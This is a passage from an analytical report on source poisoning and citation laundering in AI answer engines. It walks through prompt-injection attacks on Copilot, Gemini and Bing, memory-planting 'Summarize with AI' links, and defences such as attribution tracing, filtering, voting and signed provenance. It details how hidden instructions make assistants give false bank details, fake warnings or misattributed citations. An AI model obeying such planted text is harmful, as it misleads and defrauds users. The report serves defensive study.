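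The claim in Guo's abstract that the attacker's page drove the answer "in every measured case" covers only simpler versions of the main attack. Guo applied the narrower measure to 20 successful attacks for each of these versions. Removing the attacker's page lowered the logarithm of the false answer's probability by about 4 to 5 on average, and a drop of 4 makes an answer about 55 times less likely. In the main attack's 13 cases of nominal laundering, the broader measure showed that the attacker's page had the most influence in only 5 and the trusted page had the most in 7.

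Guo treats the 5% as the primary figure and considers the citation honest in those 7 cases. That is too generous, because a trusted page can supply most of an answer's wording while the false name comes from somewhere else, and the reader would still find no support for that name on the cited page. Nominal laundering never occurred when the original page was in place of the attacker's, so the attack caused essentially all 13 cases in the ordinary sense. The 13% is a better estimate of how often a reader would be misled in this test than the 5%, which estimates how often Guo's deletion test would confirm it.

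Even the 13% is slightly uncertain. For 5 of the 100 questions, the false answer also appeared in the retrieved text, which Guo estimates could have inflated a result by at most one case. The automatic scoring would also have counted an answer that mentioned the false name but rejected it, but Guo checked 22 apparent cases of laundering by hand and found no such answers.

### Position and repeated labels

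Without an attack, the reference model cited the source in first place in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. When Guo moved the trusted page from first to second place, nominal laundering rose from 2% to 6% for an attack that used one false sentence, and from 3% to 13% for one that told the model what to say and cite.

Guo describes the increase as three- to fourfold for every version, but it ranged from less than double to ninefold. It also wasn't entirely due to the model's preference for citing the second source. Guo moved the attacker's page to last place at the same time, and false answers became more common, rising from 27% to 48% with the single false sentence, for example.

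A smaller test suggests that a model's citations can stay with a label when that label is moved to a different page. When Guo swapped the labels, the model cited "S1" in 20% of answers and the page that originally had that label in 10%. All the rates in this test are multiples of 10%, so it may have used as few as ten questions, in which case the difference is one answer.

The effect of repeating a label varied greatly between models. With Gemma-4-E4B, a one-sentence attack that included the trusted page's label got that page cited in 76% of answers, compared with 25% for a false sentence without the label. For the reference model, the figures were 32% and 24%.

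Laundering also became more common when the developer's prompt told the reference model to cite a source for every claim. It rose from 6% to 10% with the single false sentence and from 13% to 29% with the direct instruction. That prompt also told the model to cite both sources if they conflicted, which may account for some of the increase.

### Which models are vulnerable

Guo tested the same attack on five other small open models, without adapting the articles to them. The table shows nominal laundering on the questions that combine text and tables. "Full attack" means the article with the repeated label.

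| Model | Cited the trusted page without an attack | One false sentence | Full attack | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (reference) | 25% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 18% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 22% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 33% | 30% | 32% |

Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability follows its tendency to cite, not its size or accuracy. This holds for models that hardly ever cite, since they can rarely credit a false answer to anyone, but it fits the other models poorly. Without an attack, Gemma-4-E4B cited the trusted page less often than Qwen3-8B, yet the full attack worked on Gemma-4-E4B seven times as often. The rank correlation between citing and laundering under the full attack is only 0.43 on these questions and 0.31 on a second set, where 1 would mean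 that the models rank in the same order on both measures. With six models, either figure could easily be due to chance.

The citation measure is also narrow because it counts only citations of the trusted page. Without an attack, the reference model cited that page in 25 of 100 answers but cited at least one source in 49. Guo calls Gemma the "most citation-prone" model in the abstract, but this is true only under attack. A tendency to follow instructions or repeat nearby text would explain Gemma's results better than a tendency to cite, and Guo notes that Gemma sometimes repeated the planted instruction word for word.

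In the column for a single false sentence, laundering rises steadily with citing, which fits Guo's explanation much better. In both Qwen3 models, that sentence caused more laundering than the full attack, although it didn't mention the trusted page. Perhaps the longer article was more natural to cite. If so, an attacker may not need to steer the citation when a model already cites trusted pages freely and loosely. The audits of commercial systems suggest that many of them cite loosely.

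### How far this is from a real answer engine

Guo didn't test any commercial engine, and the experiment made several things easier for the attacker. The model read three fixed sources, while ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question in the tests by Chen and Koudas. In a separate retrieval test, the articles reached the top five results 97% of the time, but the collection had only about 500 documents. A single false sentence reached the top five 26% of the time, so an attacker would probably need to write something longer for it to be retrieved.

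The order of the sources is a bigger problem for the attacker. Under Guo's rules, the attacker can't reorder the other sources, but the full attack depends on the trusted page being second. Guo suggests an attacker could influence the order indirectly, for example through titles and dates or by choosing which trusted page to target. The attacker would also have to know which label the system will give that page. ChatGPT's citations can change considerably between two runs on the same day, so both the order and the label would be hard to predict.

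The models were also much weaker than those in current products, which could have affected the results in either direction. Small models cite badly even without an attack. On questions from the second question set Guo used, the model van Dort and Heuss studied cited exactly the right documents only 0.1% of the time. A stronger model might notice that the trusted page doesn't support the false answer, though the strongest research agents Onweller and colleagues tested often missed such problems in their own citations.

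All six models wrote their markers as part of the answer. If a system adds links afterwards, as Google's description of AI Overviews suggests, repeating a label in the text might have no effect. An attacker would instead have to make the trusted page look like a good match for the false claim, and Guo didn't test that.

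## Hidden instructions that change how an answer presents itself

Guo's fake encyclopedia article influenced a model's citations without giving the model any instructions. Prompt injection is more direct, because the attacker tells the model what to write and cite. Researchers have used hidden instructions to make commercial assistants display fake security warnings and give false bank details next to a genuine file. Most of the instructions found in real use are cruder, and some are just advertising.

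### How an instruction gets into an answer

A model can treat a sentence in an email or web page as if it were part of the user's request. The user often can't see that sentence, because its author can write it in white or tiny type, or put it in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display.

An attacker can use a hidden instruction to request anything the user could, such as naming a particular source, offering a link, sounding urgent or leaving out warnings, and can also tell the model not to mention the instruction. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes a subtler method, in which part of an email or file imitates a separate document. An attacker who knows which symbols the system uses to separate documents can use them to make the model read the planted text as another search result, possibly with false details about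 its origin.

### False bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails and files. In August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed at the Black Hat conference how an outsider could use it to redirect a payment. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee, giving the attacker's bank details as those of a trusted supplier. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's account.
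2. The employee later asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details, and Copilot's search finds the email.
3. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot gives the attacker's account number but cites a legitimate-looking file.
4. The employee sends the payment to the attacker.

Without the instructions, this would have been ordinary source poisoning, and Copilot might have cited the email. The instructions let the attacker hide where the account number came from. Bargury says in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) that the answer was "still pointing to valid information that this victim actually created". That may be more reassuring than a link to a famous website, since people have little reason to doubt a file they made themselves. Opening the file would probably have exposed the fraud, but only if the employee compared the account numbers.

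Bargury counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot that checked inputs, outputs and many of the steps between, but the attack still worked. Microsoft had recently released Prompt Shields, a tool for developers that looks for instructions hidden in retrieved text. Bargury thought defences would still miss a single message written for a particular target. Lazzaro (2024) reports in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* that Microsoft's head of AI incident response said the company was working with Bargury on the problems. Lazzaro describes the attacks as proofs of concept, not as evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way.

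In February 2026, Microsoft said that Copilot now filters known injection patterns and separates users' instructions from outside content. It added that in multiple cases, behaviours reported earlier could no longer be reproduced, but it didn't say whether the bank-details attack was one of them. Copilot has had other serious flaws since then, including one described in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) that let an attacker steal emails and login codes. That attack didn't alter an answer, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 method still works.

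### A false security warning in Gemini

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that works without a citation. A researcher reported it to 0DIN, a programme that collects AI vulnerabilities. The attacker sends an email containing invisible text. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini adds a warning to its summary that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number to call.

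The warning about a Google password is convincing because it appears in a summary by Google's assistant, inside Google's email service, so it looks as though Google wrote it. The same warning in the body of an email from a stranger would look like an ordinary scam. A reader who checked the email would find no such warning there, which could make it seem even more likely to be from Google.

Figueroa gives several reasons why the attack worked. Gemini received the email's underlying code, including text that the recipient couldn't see, while safeguards mostly checked visible text. The hidden text was written as an order from an administrator, which Gemini gave higher priority. And the email needed no links or attachments, so spam filters had little to detect.

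Google responded that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links wouldn't stop the original version of the attack, which used a phone number. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reproduced the attack with a link, and reported that Google had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in real attacks. Writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that prompt injection isn't something you solve once and move on from.

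### Links that tell an assistant whom to trust

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. In its February 2026 report, Microsoft found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. Its researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

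The effect can outlast the conversation because many assistants save facts about the user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later chats. If an assistant saves the planted sentence, it may treat the sentence as the user's own preference when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later and has forgotten about the button. The new answer would not reveal the connection, but the user can usually find the sentence in the assistant's list of saved memories and delete it.

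This method may also get around the common defence of separating users' instructions from outside content. The planted sentence arrives in the box where the user normally types, so the system could easily classify it as the user's instruction.

Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, marketed as a "growth hack", that generate the buttons or their links. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Labeling a company's website as trusted could also help strangers who post comments there, since the assistant might treat their comments as trusted too.

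Microsoft's evidence shows that companies are trying this, but not how well it works. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a business that loses its savings after an assistant plays down the risks of cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. It didn't report how many people clicked the buttons or whether any recommendations changed, only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. That may not help much if the assistant has saved a company as an authority, because it could cite that company's own pages.

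### Preference manipulation on Bing and Perplexity

An instruction on a web page can also promote a product directly. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) called this a preference manipulation attack in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* and tested it on engines that are now at least two years old. They published 50 web pages about invented products and asked Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% with them.

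The recommendation rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%, so the attack didn't displace them (Bing could recommend more than one camera). When all the cameras were invented, the attack did hurt a competitor. Bing had always recommended both of two similar cameras, but once one camera's page contained an instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

The researchers told Bing in their questions to search their website, so they didn't have to get their pages into the results themselves. They avoided this advantage in the test most relevant to trust cues by using two pages that ranked in the top five results for their research group's name. In a footnote on one of them, the group's GitHub page, they added an instruction presenting that page as the only reliable source about the group. GPT-4o and Perplexity then told users that the GitHub page was the most reliable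 source. Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the group's main website, although it was the top result in an ordinary search.

Nestaas and colleagues also found that each seller gained by adding an instruction, but when several did so, all of them were recommended less often than if none had. The researchers told the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

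Two teams have since searched the web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. This is a minimum, because the search could miss instructions in unfamiliar wording or other languages. Adding pages from two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to people viewing the pages.

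Most of these instructions had nothing to do with trust cues. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them output random numbers. Others told AI companies not to reuse the page or were meant to catch bots. Only 1,521 were attempts to manipulate reputation, mostly by promoting content or products, demanding positive reviews or telling the model to cite the page.

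The 542 instructions that demanded citations are weaker evidence of a trend than they seem, because they came from only two hosts. A single template on one host, which told models to trust no other source, appears to account for 541 of them. The wider practice still seems to last. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

Google reported a similar search in April 2026 and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI systems. Malicious instructions, those meant to steal data or destroy files, increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying number, and it described the attempts as unsophisticated. Both searches missed most social media, private emails and documents, so they couldn't have found attacks like those demonstrated on Copilot and Gemini.

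### How well current models resist

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they found would work. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different instructions, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The table shows how often a model followed the instruction instead, pointed it out, or failed to produce a usable summary.

| Models | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out | Failed |
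|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, open | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed-source | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Models followed 3.9% of hidden instructions when they received a page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its code, which can show that a passage is hidden. Part of this difference arose because the code of many pages was too long for some models, so those models produced no output and couldn't follow the instructions. In six cases, a model warned about an instruction and still followed it.

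These low rates are reassuring about the instructions now on the web, but less so about what a competent attacker could do. Many of the instructions asked for something absurd, which is easy to detect as unrelated to summarising a page. A request to favour one source or product fits much more naturally into an answer.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested whether frontier models use a hidden goal that is already in their context, as it would be if an assistant had saved one of the instructions that Microsoft found. When the goal was close to the subject of the user's question, GPT-5.5 used it in 54.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 42.0%, and these were among the more resistant models. Models used goals that promoted a product or brand most often, at 41.5% of the time on average.

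The two studies aren't directly comparable because *Hidden in Memory* counted any use of the goal, even a slight one, while Khodayari and colleagues counted only answers that followed the instruction instead of the task. The attack in *Hidden in Memory* also requires the attacker to get the goal into the assistant's memory first. Still, the gap between 0.6% and 54.0% is a good reason not to assume that an assistant that resists crude commands will resist all hidden instructions.

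Training models to resist hidden instructions can also have side effects. *The Injection Paradox* (2026), which tested GPT and Claude models on requests for wireless earbuds, reports that an instruction to recommend a brand can make safety-trained models suppress that brand. This would discourage companies from planting instructions to promote themselves, but it might also let them harm a competitor by planting an instruction to recommend it.

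## Checking which source supports an answer and which caused it

A model that ignores every hidden instruction can still repeat a false claim from a planted page or credit the claim to the wrong source. Providers can look for both problems by checking an answer against its sources. Software can guarantee that a quotation matches its source, a second model can judge whether a source supports a claim, and rerunning the question without a source can show whether that source caused the claim. None of these checks can establish whether the source is true.

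### Quotations copied by software

Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers, describes a system in which software rather than the model inserts the quotations. The developer sends Claude a question and some documents, and the software splits the documents into sentences. Claude's answer contains pointers to particular sentences, and the software replaces each pointer with the sentence's exact text and its location, such as a page number in a PDF. Anthropic guarantees that every pointer leads to a document the developer supplied.

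This kind of quotation lets readers confirm where the words came from. Willison, who writes a software blog, calls it a form of fact-checking, but it is one only in that sense. Claude still chooses which sentence to quote, and that sentence may not support the claim. An article might report a rumour in one sentence and deny it in the next, and Claude might quote only the first. Some claims may also have no quotation, since Anthropic doesn't guarantee one for each.

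Copied quotations could still expose citation laundering. In the example where an AI names Colin Farrell and cites a trusted page, the reader would see a genuine sentence from that page that doesn't mention Farrell. But the quotations wouldn't expose a planted page that the answer cites correctly, because the software would accurately copy the page's false sentence.

### Support checking

A support checker is usually another language model that reads a claim and the cited source and judges whether the source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. Accuracy depends heavily on the checker and the claims. In the earlier audits of citations, AI checkers found rates of support that differed somewhat from those found by people or by other AI checkers.

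Guo got a much worse result with a strict checker. Without any attack, the reference model cited a source in 49 of its 100 answers, and the checker rejected 29 of those (59%). The errors were concentrated in sentences such as "this information is from S2", which contain no claim for a source to support. Guo counts all 29 as false alarms, but some rejections were probably right, because the model got many questions wrong. Many questions also required combining a text with a table, so a correct answer might not follow from either source alone.

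The checker rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from Guo's main attack, but it also rejected about 59% of ordinary answers, so a rejection is weak evidence of laundering. If 100 out of 10,000 cited answers were laundered, the checker would reject about 85 of them at these rates, along with about 5,860 of the other 9,900. Only about 1.4% of the rejected answers would be laundered.

The checker could skip sentences that only name a source. Guo argues that this would let the attack through, because the attack's planted sentence also names a source. But that sentence also claims that the answer is Farrell, so the checker could still test it.

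Guo also objects that a checker reading only the cited source can't distinguish laundering from an honest mistake. That may not matter to a reader, since the citation fails to support the claim in either case. A planted page that is cited correctly is a bigger problem, because it would pass the check.

### The causal citation gap

To detect laundering, Guo proposes comparing the cited source with the source that influenced the answer most. The causal citation gap is

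$$\text{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much the model's predictions change without source $i$, and $b$ is the cited source. The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence.

We can add a second genuine page to the earlier invented example, in which the model gave Farrell a 90% chance and the correct answer 10%.

| Source removed | Farrell's chance without it | Influence | Gap if the answer cites it |
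|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted page | 85% | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| Another genuine page | 80% | 0.04 | 1.72 |
| Attacker's page | 10% | 1.76 | 0 |

An answer that cites the trusted page has a gap of 1.75, which should raise suspicion. If it cites the attacker's page instead, there is no gap, and the citation is faithful even though the answer is false.

The measure ignores the direction of a source's influence. If removing the trusted page raised Farrell's chance from 90% to 99%, the page would score 0.14 even though it had made that false answer less likely. A page that contradicts a false claim can therefore look like one of its causes, which makes the gap smaller and laundering harder to detect.

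Guo's defence reruns the model without each source in turn and flags the answer if the gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the gap doesn't exceed it for about 95% of answers given without an attack. When the defence flags an answer, it removes the most influential source and asks the model again.

| Attack | Laundering without the defence | Laundering with it | Laundered answers caught | False alarms |
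|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 13% | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Main attack | 13% | 7% | 46% | 15% |
| Main attack, adapted to the defence | 21% | 12% | 43% | Not given |

False alarms are measured as a share of the answers with citations. The model answered correctly on its second attempt in roughly 40% of flagged cases, and its accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%.

In the adapted attack, the attacker's page also quotes the trusted page. The quotes were meant to hide the gap by increasing the trusted page's influence, but the defence caught almost the same share of laundered answers as before. The attack gained because the model cited the trusted page in 40% of answers instead of 25%. With the defence, laundering rose from 7% to 12%, almost as high as the original attack achieved without it. Each rate comes from only 100 questions, so the rise could be due to chance.

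The defence also works only if a model's ordinary citations are mostly faithful. Some models that frequently cite sources had large gaps even without an attack. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging their ordinary answers caught no laundering, and a threshold of zero caused false alarms in 28% to 45% of cases.

The check takes four passes through the model for three sources, and would take 27 for the 26 pages that ChatGPT consulted on average in Chen and Koudas's tests. The check also needs the model's probabilities, which providers have but outsiders often don't.

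### When several sources produce an answer together

Removing one source at a time can fail to show which sources caused an answer when several support the same claim. If two planted pages make the same false claim and either is enough to produce the answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. An attacker can cause this by publishing the claim twice. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) put five malicious texts or instructions into the material for each question. Removing one passage at a time identified only 13% to 34% of the malicious passages, depending on the dataset.

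Testing each source alone has the opposite weakness. A model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from one page that says Alice is taller than Bob and another that says Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither page is enough by itself, so both would seem irrelevant.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players, handles both cases. It adds the sources in every possible order and averages the change each one makes when added. In this table, a source scores 1 if it fully accounts for the answer and 0 if it makes no difference.

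| Two pages behind an answer | Remove each page | Test each page alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The drawback is that the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources can be ordered in 6 ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million, so practical tools test a sample of the orders.

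### Tracing an answer after the event

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the text given to the model and records how likely the model is to give the same answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each sentence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so a small number of runs is enough, such as 32 for a text of 98 sentences in one example. When an attacker had inserted an instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

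Because the method assigns each source a fixed amount of influence, it can't fully represent cases where either of two pages would be enough, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to work poorly when many sources repeat the same information. It may also find no source for a claim the model learned in training, even if one of the pages the model was given supports that claim.

ContextCite can also improve checks of whether a source supports an answer. If the sentences that caused a claim don't support it, the claim is more likely to be wrong. A small Llama model was better at judging its own answers when it was given only the sentences ContextCite had picked, rather than the whole text.

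TracLLM is designed for much longer material. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group's influence, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until each group contains a single passage. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on a small Llama model, again with five malicious texts or instructions per question.

| Method | Passages with injected instructions found | Seconds per answer | Poisoned texts found | Seconds per answer |
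|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 13–18% | 182–464 | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Test each alone | 77–83% | 4–5 | 76–87% | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 60–70% | 362–648 | 74–83% | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 77–84% | 359–645 | 79–89% | 96–144 |

Testing each passage alone took a tiny fraction of the time TracLLM needed and worked almost as well, because any one of the malicious texts could usually produce the false answer. But when an attack needed two texts together, TracLLM found 95% of the injected instructions and 91% of the poisoned texts, while testing each passage alone found 14% and 36%.

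A provider could also ask the model which passages it used, but an attacker can easily interfere with the model's answer. When asked, GPT-4o identified 78% to 88% of the poisoned texts, but only 37% to 55% when the texts also contained an instruction not to cite them.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM, when it uses Shapley values, finds every responsible passage when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, or when all of them are needed. The tool must also be set to return at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. An attack could fit neither case, for example if any two of five planted pages were enough.

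RAGOrigin, the tool that Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported. It searches beyond the passages the model read, because a poisoned text that ranked slightly too low could cause the same error once someone removes the others. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks the texts in the database by similarity to the question and has the model answer from one small batch at a time. It stops when half of the batches tested no longer produce the wrong answer.
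2. It scores each text in those batches on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer when the model reads nothing else.
3. It divides the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned.

Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most about 1% of poisoned ones. It took about two seconds per case. TracLLM took about a hundred times longer, but the two times aren't directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues ran RAGOrigin's steps in parallel on a machine with eight graphics processors and tested it on different tasks.

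RAGOrigin always produces a high-scoring group of texts, so it could flag harmless texts as poisoned if the model's error had nothing to do with poisoning. An investigator therefore has to establish first that poisoning was the cause, which makes RAGOrigin more suitable for cleaning a database after an attack than for checking every answer. ContextCite is better for routine checks, and TracLLM is better for investigating long documents in which several passages may have combined to produce the answer.

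### Filtering pages before the model answers

Tracing tools help only after the model has produced an answer. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested defences meant to stop a false claim from reaching the user. They used 247 questions, each with five web pages. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one page in two ways. One version used GEO techniques but kept the facts, as an honest publisher might. The other also added a false claim, with fabricated evidence for it.

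Three models answered the questions. An AI judge gave each answer one point for stating the false claim, half a point for hedging it or giving it alongside the truth, and no points for a correct answer. The table shows the average score as a percentage. The last column shows how each defence changed accuracy on pages without the false claim.

| Defence | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.5-35B | Llama-4-Scout | Change in accuracy (points) |
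|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 55.9% | 54.7% | – |
| Granite Guardian | 51.4% | 53.8% | 56.9% | −0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.8% | 51.4% | 54.3% | +0.1 |
| NeMo Self-Check | 50.2% | 52.0% | 0.4% | −29.6 |
| C-GEO Guard | 30.6% | 29.4% | 27.5% | +0.2 |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard are filters that detect harmful content, such as material that breaks safety rules. An ordinary-looking article with a false fact isn't harmful in that sense, and each filter removed less than 1% of the passages from the false pages' question sets.

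Granite Guardian seemed to harm Llama-4-Scout's results, with 74 answers getting worse and 57 getting better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim, but this can't explain most of the 131 changes, because the filter removed only about 17 passages across all 247 questions. Most of the changes probably came from variation between runs or in the judge's scoring. The same variation could account for much of the small benefit that the two filters seemed to have on other models.

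NeMo Self-Check has the model that wrote an answer judge whether the retrieved passages support it. A planted passage does support the false claim, so this check is unlikely to catch it. With Qwen, it blocked 8 answers based on false pages and 12 based on the original pages. With Llama-4-Scout, it scored 0.4% because it refused almost everything, including 98.4% of answers based on the original pages.

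Zheng and colleagues built C-GEO Guard, a small model trained to tell deceptive rewrites from honest ones. It cut the average score by nearly half, but it had an advantage because Claude had written its training examples with the same instructions used in the test. When GPT 5.5 rewrote the pages using independently written instructions, C-GEO Guard lowered Qwen's score by about a third, from 50.6% to 34.4%.

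That is still a substantial reduction, but nobody has tested the guard against an attacker who knows how it works. It learns patterns such as fake citations and invented endorsements and doesn't check facts, so a plainly written lie might get past it. According to its documentation, counter-geo's *c-geo-guard*, it "is not a general factuality checker".

### Limiting what one source can do

A system can also limit the damage from a bad source without identifying it. RobustRAG, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has the model answer separately from each retrieved text and then combines the answers. This prevents a single page from changing how the model treats the others, which can happen when it reads them all together.

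The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote, which also shows where a guarantee can come from. Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ of the pages. Each replacement can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if

$$\text{lead} > 2k.$$

If seven of ten pages give the correct answer and two give the same wrong one, the correct answer leads by five votes. It survives if an attacker replaces two pages, but might not if the attacker replaces three. If all ten pages agree, it survives four replacements. Zhang and colleagues note that RobustRAG fails when an attacker poisons more than half of the retrieved texts, but an attacker can win a simple vote with fewer when the honest pages disagree.

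The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker controls only a few of the retrieved pages. This is hard to ensure when vendors sell coordinated posts in bulk, as some do in China.
- Enough honest pages exist. On an invented subject, every page the system finds may be the attacker's.
- One page is enough to answer the question. If the answer depends on combining two pages, the model may not find it when it reads them separately.
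- The system can recognise when two answers agree. This is easy for a date but much harder for a paragraph of advice.

Even when all of these hold, the method guarantees only that a few bad pages won't change the result. If the honest pages all copied the same mistake, that mistake would win the vote. The method also requires a separate model run for every page.

Counting publishers instead of pages would make it harder to influence an answer by posting many copies of a page. But the system would need to identify which pages come from the same publisher, and an operator with hundreds of accounts has a strong incentive to hide that.

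## Verifying who published a source and how far to trust it

A system that counts publishers instead of pages has to identify who published each page. A browser checks that a page comes from the website in its address bar, but that check doesn't carry over when someone copies the text or an answer engine takes an extract. A digital signature can stay with the content and link it to a publisher. It doesn't show whether the content is true, so some researchers also want to rate sources and give the higher-rated ones more influence over the answer.

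### How a signature links content to a publisher

The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose a ministry wants to sign a notice about passport fees:

1. The ministry's software runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the notice would produce a different string.
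2. The software puts this hash in a record, along with statements about who made the file and how. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the ministry should have.
3. An authority that has checked the ministry's identity issues a certificate. The certificate connects the ministry's name to a public key, which anyone can use to test the signature.
4. The reader's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list. It should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate.
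5. The software shows the result, often as a badge that opens to give the signer's name.

The UK government began testing this on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. *Media Provenance*, from the news media standards body IPTC, describes a list of news publishers whose identity the IPTC has verified.

### How much content carries a signature

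C2PA began with images, video and audio, but now covers text too. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, explains how to embed a credential in plain text as a string of invisible characters. Version 2.4 also has a method for web pages, according to the documentation for *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

An answer engine using these credentials would need to verify the full page before taking an extract, then keep its own record of the result. The hash matches only the text as the publisher signed it, so a short extract would fail the check. A system that deletes invisible characters to block hidden instructions would also have to read the credential before deleting them.

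Very little content is signed so far. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by July 2026 only 15 of 6,845 images collected from websites (0.22%) had a credential, and 13 of those were valid. Most of these credentials don't identify a publisher. OpenAI, Adobe and Canva had issued the certificates for 11 of them, which points to the tool that made or edited the image. The other four came from the IPTC's own website. Support for the idea is far ahead of its use, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* counts more than 6,000 members in its community.

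*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence against a page.

*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offers cryptographic provenance (signed records of origin) for the documents its systems search. A draft internet standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), lets bots sign their requests to websites but doesn't sign the pages they receive.

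### Signed records with misleading vectors

Some devices answer questions offline using signed packs of text. To save time, a pack may also include vectors, the lists of numbers used to match each text to a question. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) shows that a dishonest publisher can combine harmless text with misleading vectors, so that the device retrieves the wrong passage. The signature is still valid because it covers both the text and the vectors, but verifying it doesn't check whether they match.

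The device can recompute the vectors, but different hardware gives slightly different results, so a checker may accept small differences. An attacker can use that allowance. Suppose the right passage is at an angle of 40° from the question and the closest wrong one is at 43°. If the checker accepts a difference of 3.6°, the attacker can move the wrong passage to 39.4° and put it first. The share of questions exposed to this is

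$$\text{HR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{questions with a margin below } \arccos \tau}{\text{questions where the right passage ranks first}},$$

where the margin is the gap between the two angles (3° here) and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity the checker accepts.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set one tolerance by comparing the full-precision and low-precision versions of a small model, but that tolerance left 98% to 100% of questions exposed to attack. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, an attack within that tolerance reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%. They propose that the device compare coarsely rounded versions of the vectors and then store its own version. This method accepted every honestly computed vector they sampled and gave the publisher no way to cheat. An answer engine that computes its own vectors from web pages is less exposed, because an attacker would need access to its database.

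### What a valid signature leaves open

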